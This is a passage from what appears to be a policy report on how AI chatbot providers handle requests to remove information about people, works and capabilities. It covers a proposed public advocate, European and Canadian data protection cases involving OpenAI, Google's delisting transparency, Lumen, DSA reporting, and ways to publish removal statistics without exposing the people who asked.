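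A general line like this doesn't tell the investor what is missing, so it should come with a way to ask for a review. Staff could then check whether a filter changed the answer and narrow the filter if it removed too much. If the filter worked correctly, they should send the same standard reply they would send to someone whose answer had nothing removed. If the provider used unlearning instead of a filter, staff can only compare the answer with one from an older model.

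When a provider withholds lyrics or a capability, the notice can be specific because it exposes no private person. The chatbot can say that it has withheld a song's lyrics at the publisher's request and explain how to object. If the provider refuses a laboratory access to a biology model, the laboratory should get written reasons and a review by an outside body, much as a suspended user does under the Digital Services Act.

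Giving publishers formal standing would help less. A newspaper could defend a page that a chatbot retrieves, but a right to object would require telling the newspaper about the request, which the Swedish authority forbade. The right also wouldn't cover facts that the model learned from many sources. Providers should consult publishers as witnesses in difficult cases and have someone else argue the public's side.

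That could be an independent advocate who would argue for keeping the information. American law has a partial precedent. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government, so in 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers to argue before it in cases that raise new legal questions. An advocate for the public could read a removal request in confidence, without alerting the publisher or the requester's neighbours. In Keller's case, the advocate might check the company register and discover that the supposed gardener had founded an investment firm the month before.

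The advocate wouldn't need to see requests about private phone numbers. Suppose a provider received 177,000 requests a year, as Google did in 2024, and sent her one in ten. At 20 minutes each, these would take 5,900 hours, or the work of about four people. The provider could apply a temporary filter while she considered an urgent request. A regulator should appoint her and set her budget, even if the provider pays, because otherwise the provider could replace her for objecting too often.

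| Request | Who might lose an answer | Would they notice? | Who could speak for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private phone number | Hardly anyone | No | Nobody needed |
| Old conviction | Investors, journalists, historians | Rarely | Advocate |
| False claim about someone with a common name | Namesakes, if the filter is too broad | Rarely | Advocate |
| Song lyrics | Licensed singers, critics, parodists | Usually, if the chatbot explains the block | The users themselves |
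| Hazardous biology | Researchers and doctors | Usually | The users themselves, before an outside body |

The advocate can contest single decisions, but some questions come up in thousands of requests. One is whether a provider may remove a true fact from every answer or only from answers about the person concerned. A small panel could decide a few such cases each year and publish its reasons without identifying anyone. The advocate and people whose requests were refused should both be able to bring cases. The panel's rulings should bind the provider in similar cases. If the provider could ignore them, the panel would be as weak as the European dispute bodies have been with Meta. Several providers could share one panel, which would make it harder for any of them to control the panel's budget and would give users the same rules across those providers' chatbots.

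The advocate would probably be the most useful of these measures for requests about people, because she can object even if nobody notices a missing answer. No older regime has tested the idea on removal requests, so a provider should start with one category, such as old convictions, and use random audits to check whether her objections are usually right.

### Complaints to data protection authorities

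Only people whose own data are at stake have the right to complain to a data protection authority, so a user who can no longer get an answer about somebody else can't complain there.

Complaints about OpenAI in the EU now mostly end up with the Irish data protection regulator. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead in cross-border cases. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024.

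A Dutch case shows that a complainant can get a useful promise from an AI company without getting a ruling on whether its search for their data was good enough. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training material. Unhappy with the reply, they complained in October to the Dutch authority, which sent the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission six months later. OpenAI eventually said that their email address did not appear in the training data and promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The complainant had already said they were still dissatisfied, but did not respond to the commission's last invitation to object. The commission treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed it in May 2025, 19 months after it was made.

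Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, has waited longer. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) went to the Norwegian authority and named OpenAI's American company as the respondent, but Ireland had taken the lead by the end of June 2025. Twenty months after filing the case, noyb still listed it as pending and had logged nothing since the move. An earlier complaint about false information also moved from Austria to Ireland. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb had asked the Austrian authority not to apply the one-stop shop.

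In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign, after finding, among other things, that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 and published its full reasoning in May. PPC Land (2026) explains that the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that if a company acquires a main European base during an investigation, the authority must hand the case to the new lead regulator unless it has already made a final decision. Under that rule, Italy should have handed the case to Ireland, which had become the lead regulator nine months before the fine.

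The Italian authority argued that the rule covered only continuing infringements, and that OpenAI's had ended. The judge replied that a court would then have to examine the merits to decide who had the power to examine them. That reasoning is sensible on jurisdiction, but it left open whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the Italian authority's decision had been Europe's only final GDPR decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

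Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through penalties. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The regulator opened another inquiry into X in February 2026 over Grok's sexualised images (Data Protection Commission (2026)). These interventions can help many people at once, but they don't resolve individual removal requests.

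The Irish regulator's caseload makes quick individual decisions unlikely. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* records 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and 208 cross-border complaints that the regulator concluded as lead authority. Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts in early 2026 were 60% above their 2024 level, largely because people now use language models to write their complaints.

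In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts did decide the merits, finding that OpenAI had not given people adequate ways to see, correct and delete their personal information. OpenAI promised to clarify within six months how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, Dataconomy reports. The investigation began in 2023 and examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had replaced by the time the regulators published their findings.

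## Reporting removals without exposing the people who asked

If providers regularly published statistics on removal requests, the public could learn whether a provider refuses nearly every request or grants too many, much sooner than through an investigation like Canada's. But a detailed report can lead readers to the facts that people wanted hidden. Google has faced this problem since 2014, and for years it published little more than totals.

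### Google's totals and the pressure for more

By 18 July 2014, seven weeks after opening its request form, Google had received 91,000 delisting requests covering more than 300,000 links. It told regulators it had delisted about half of the links, according to the legal paper *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (2025). Google's public report gave similar totals and a few anonymised examples. Readers could see how often Google delisted links, but not whether most of those links concerned home addresses or politicians' scandals.

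In May 2015, 80 academics from 57 universities published an open letter asking Google for aggregate data on its delisting decisions. They wanted this "without compromising privacy", according to RIIPL, a research institute at Rutgers University. By then Google had received more than 254,000 requests and delisted about 41% of the 922,630 links it had evaluated, eWeek reported.

Two months later the Guardian found some of the missing data in the source code of old versions of Google's transparency report. More than 95% of about 220,000 requests came from people who were not criminals, politicians or public figures (Davidson, 2015, *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google*). Google had granted nearly half of the requests about private information, but less than a quarter of those about political and public figures, according to CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from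 everyday folk, leaked data shows*. The privacy group EPIC said in *Leaked Google Data* (2015) that the figures undercut sensational claims by Google and some media companies about who was using the right.

Google confirmed that the data were authentic but said they came from a test it had dropped because the results were too unreliable to publish. The exact percentages may therefore be inaccurate. Still, the leak showed that Google could sort its requests into informative categories without naming anyone.

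By August 2017 Google had delisted over 785,000 links, but according to *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025), nobody outside the company could tell from its headline figures whether these were news articles, blog posts or revenge porn. In 2018 Google added most of what the academics had wanted. Its *Updating our “right to be forgotten” Transparency Report* describes four breakdowns: whether the requester was a private individual, what information about them the page contained, what kind of site it was on, and how often Google delisted each type of content.

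The new data went back only to January 2016, when Google's reviewers started labelling each link. An AI provider should label requests from the start, because labelling them later means rereading thousands of private files.

### Lumen's archive of notices

Copyright reporting has been more open. Lumen, the archive that Urban and colleagues used to study faulty notices, started in the early 2000s as Chilling Effects and is based at Harvard. Google and some other companies send it copies of the takedown notices they receive, and Google's search results often link to the notice behind a missing result. Anyone can then see who complained, when, and about which work.

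This openness lets outsiders find abuse that they couldn't detect from totals, which count forged court orders together with genuine ones. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, for example, used Lumen to trace forged orders that people had sent to Google to get criticism of themselves delisted.

Lumen removes private contact details from the takedown notices it publishes. It also hides the full web addresses of the disputed material from casual visitors, who see only the site's domain and the number of addresses. Rightsholders had complained that a public list of addresses worked as a directory of pirated copies, and in a defamation complaint the address leads readers to the alleged libel. Visitors can request the addresses in a single notice, and researchers can apply for wider access.

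Google doesn't send the European delisting requests it receives to Lumen. A public copy of Martin Keller's request would reveal which conviction he wanted hidden, so only a restricted version of Lumen's approach could work for requests like his.

### The European database and report templates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a record of each decision as well as totals. Since September 2023, online platforms have had to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict a user's content. The statement gives the rule the content broke and whether software made the decision, but leaves out the content and the user's name. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms in the past six months, about 21 million a day. Software alone made 43% of the decisions.

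Those totals are a poor measure of how platforms treat speech, because a few marketplaces submit most of the statements. Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of product delistings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*. The statements also contain little detail. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which graded 25 real statements, notes that the database has to exclude personal data. Outsiders can therefore study patterns in the decisions but can't check whether any one of them was right.

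Platforms also publish periodic reports, and since July 2025 they have had to use a standard template. The template sorts moderation data into fifteen main categories, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The categories match those in the database so that anyone can check one source against the other.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first standardised reports from eight social networks, for the second half of 2025, with 630 million statements from the same period. The two sources should have given roughly the same numbers.

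| Actions, July to December 2025 | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on its own initiative | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| LinkedIn, on its own initiative | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, on its own initiative (excluding ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X, on its own initiative | None | 20.87 million |
| Snapchat, after notices of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |

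YouTube's report contained about 176 times as many of these actions as the database. X filed its statements a median of 31 days after its decisions, although the act requires them "without undue delay". YouTube also reported its software's recall, the share of rule-breaking items it catches, as 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for ads. It is more plausible that the company calculated the two figures differently than that its software misses nearly every rule-breaking post.

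Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell from the published data what caused the mismatches. A company's teams may prepare the two sources separately, or its staff may interpret the same term differently. The researchers recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. An AI provider could avoid many of these mismatches by generating every published figure from one log of decisions.

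### Working out who asked

Even a bare list of delisted links can expose the people who requested the removals. When Google still told websites which of their pages it had delisted, the BBC, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian republished some of the links. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), Xue, Magno and colleagues collected 283 of these links and tried to identify the requesters.

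The method needed only a search engine. The researchers searched for each name in an article, 2.1 on average, together with the article's title. If the link was missing from the results, that person was the requester, because Google hides a delisted link only in searches for the requester's name. This identified 80 people behind 103 of the links. It failed for the other 180, probably because most of those articles didn't name the requester.

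The researchers then showed that an attacker doesn't need a list. They downloaded articles from the Spanish newspaper El Mundo, selected 4,164 that mentioned terms such as "fraud" or "convicted", and ran 6,410 searches pairing names with titles. Two articles disappeared from the results only when the search included a particular name. That is a small yield, but software can run these searches with little effort. Xue and colleagues guessed that an attacker could find 30% to 40% of the delisted news links in the EU this way. They thought delisted links to social networks would be much harder to find. Facebook, for example, had about 13,000 in May 2016, scattered among the pages of more than 1.65 billion users.

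When newspapers republished the links, the requesters didn't usually get more attention. Of the 44 whom people had mentioned on Twitter, 20 got more mentions in the two months afterwards and 24 got fewer. One person's mentions rose about 31-fold, though this may have been chance. The newspapers didn't say who had made the requests, and naming them could have done far more harm.

Google could defeat the search test by hiding the article from every search, but this would remove much more than the law requires. A chatbot provider faces the same trade-off. If it hides Keller's conviction only from questions about him, someone can ask who was convicted after his company collapsed, then ask about Keller, and notice that the second answer omits the conviction. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the person would have to ask both questions several times. The provider should tell Keller about this weakness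 before he chooses this kind of filter.

### Comparing a model before and after

Unlearning can also leak information about the data it removes. Someone who can question a model before and after a removal can look for what changed, and Grasshoff and colleagues cite experiments in which this made it easier to tell whether given data had been in the training set. In other experiments, attackers reconstructed the removed data with high confidence. The problem affects exact removal as well as approximate unlearning.

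A very simple model shows why. Suppose a model does nothing but report the average salary of ten employees, €41,000. One of them has her data removed, and the retrained model reports an average of €40,000 for the other nine. Anyone who saw both answers can calculate her salary:

removed salary = (10 × 41,000) − (9 × 40,000) = €50,000

The removal was perfect, and the new model contains nothing about her. The two versions together still reveal her salary, which neither reveals alone.

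A language model is far more complicated, and nobody can simply subtract a single document's effect on its weights. An attacker can still test guesses, though. They could write 1,000 sentences about people in a town and measure how well the older and newer versions of the model predict each one. If the newer version is much worse at predicting one sentence about a fraud conviction but about the same on the rest, the provider probably removed something related to that sentence. The older model might have revealed the conviction on its own, but the comparison also shows that someone wanted it hidden.

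The risk of exposing people who asked for removals is greatest when a provider publishes its weights, because anyone can keep the old version and compare it with the new one. Providers that keep their weights private often leave older models available to business customers, who can compare their answers with those of the new model.

A provider can make the comparison less informative by saving up removals and carrying them out together with ordinary training on new data. A change caused by one request among thousands is much harder to isolate. The provider can rely on filters in the meantime. It should also keep individual removals out of its release notes, because an attacker could learn where to look from a note that version 4.2 "no longer discusses one resident of Graz".

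### What AI providers publish now

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for user data other than the content of conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The page links to reports under the Digital Services Act but has no heading for privacy or copyright removals. Governments can also ask for "content removal" through OpenAI's official portal, but the page's headline figures don't include those requests.

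OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the video generator Sora 1 and some smaller services. OpenAI received no orders from EU member states that year to remove illegal content or provide information. The accompanying spreadsheets count notices of illegal content and the company's own moderation actions. These categories are better suited to a service that hosts posts than to one whose model writes the disputed sentence. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, for instance, lists actions such as closing an account, disabling a shared chat and blocking a web page from ChatGPT's search results, but not stopping the model from repeating a false claim.

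Some of OpenAI's counting rules could mislead readers. The company records warnings to users as suspensions of service. It also reports the median handling time for a broad category of notices as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of 2 hours, and two others have three notices each, with medians of 90 and 100 hours. OpenAI would report 90 hours for the category, although it handled at least 500 of the 1,006 notices within 2 hours.

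The best-known European reports from other AI companies cover their older services. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to the reports of the largest services in the EU. Google's reports cover Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, Microsoft's cover Bing and LinkedIn, and Meta's cover Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp Channels. None of the services listed is a standalone chatbot, and Anthropic isn't listed. Google's separate count of delisting requests covers links in web search, so it doesn't show how often people ask for changes to Gemini's answers.

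### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

ChatGPT will soon join that list. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a status for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

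The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, undergo a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish a moderation report every six months, covering its moderators' qualifications and languages. The first report is due within six months of designation, by the end of February 2027.

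It is less clear whether these duties reach answers that ChatGPT writes from memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because in many chats it never searches the web. They argue that the chat function may count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. That seems sensible, because users get both kinds of answer in the same window and often can't tell them apart.

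Even on a generous reading, the reporting rules leave gaps. The duty to send individual statements to the European database applies to online platforms, so designating OpenAI as a search engine doesn't by itself require it to send them. The standard template also focuses on illegal content and breaches of a company's own rules, so the figures may leave out requests made under data protection law, such as a person asking OpenAI to stop repeating a true but outdated fact.

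### A minimum report

AI providers can fill these gaps voluntarily by publishing a short report every six months. For each kind of request, it should give the number decided, the share granted, the usual remedy, the median time taken and the number of decisions later reversed. It should also give error rates from a random audit, with margins of error, separately for granted and refused requests.

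| Kind of request (invented figures) | Decided | Granted | Most common remedy | Median time | Reversed | Wrongly granted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact details | 12,000 | 95% | General filter | 2 days | 60 | 1% | 10% |
| False statements about a person | 4,000 | 70% | Filter for the claim | 12 days | 200 | 5% | 8% |
| Old convictions | 1,500 | 40% | Filter for questions about the person | 24 days | 90 | 12% | 6% |
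| Copyrighted works | 2,500 | 60% | Near-match filter | 9 days | 150 | 8% | 5% |
| Capabilities | 20 | 25% | Filter in one country | 30 days | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The overall grant rate of 81% is almost no help in judging the quality of the decisions, but the individual rows are more useful. About 60 of the provider's 600 refusals of requests about contact details were wrong, so some people's phone numbers are still exposed. For convictions, the provider wrongly granted about 72 requests and wrongly refused about 54, so its reviewers need clearer guidance, not just a stricter rule.

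The provider should publish its definitions too. "Granted" might mean that it removed everything the person asked for, or only part of it. A reversal might follow a complaint from the requester or an objection from someone else. If the provider changes a definition, it should recalculate the previous period's figures so that readers can compare the two periods.

Small counts can reveal who made a request. Suppose the provider broke down its 600 granted conviction requests by country, and only one came from Malta. A Maltese journalist who had noticed a gap in the chatbot's answer about a local businessman would have good evidence that the businessman had requested the removal. The provider should combine countries with few requests until each group contains at least ten. Leaving Malta's row blank wouldn't be enough, because readers could subtract the other countries' counts from the total.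 A counter that updates daily creates a similar risk, since someone could match a change in the total to a change in the chatbot's answers.

Anonymised examples help readers understand the rules, but a few ordinary details can identify someone. "A former finance director of a failed building company, now a gardener" would identify Keller to anyone who knew him. The provider could instead write "a former company officer convicted of a financial offence more than 15 years ago" and wait a year before publishing the example.

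The provider can usually report more detail about requests concerning works and capabilities. Unless a court forbids it, the provider can name the government agency that wanted a subject blocked, quote the law it cited and say what the provider did. It can send copyright complaints to Lumen after removing private contact details and any prompts that reliably extract the work. For requests about people, the provider should keep the individual files private but let auditors and approved researchers examine a random sample on its premises, so that they can check the published error rates without taking any names away.
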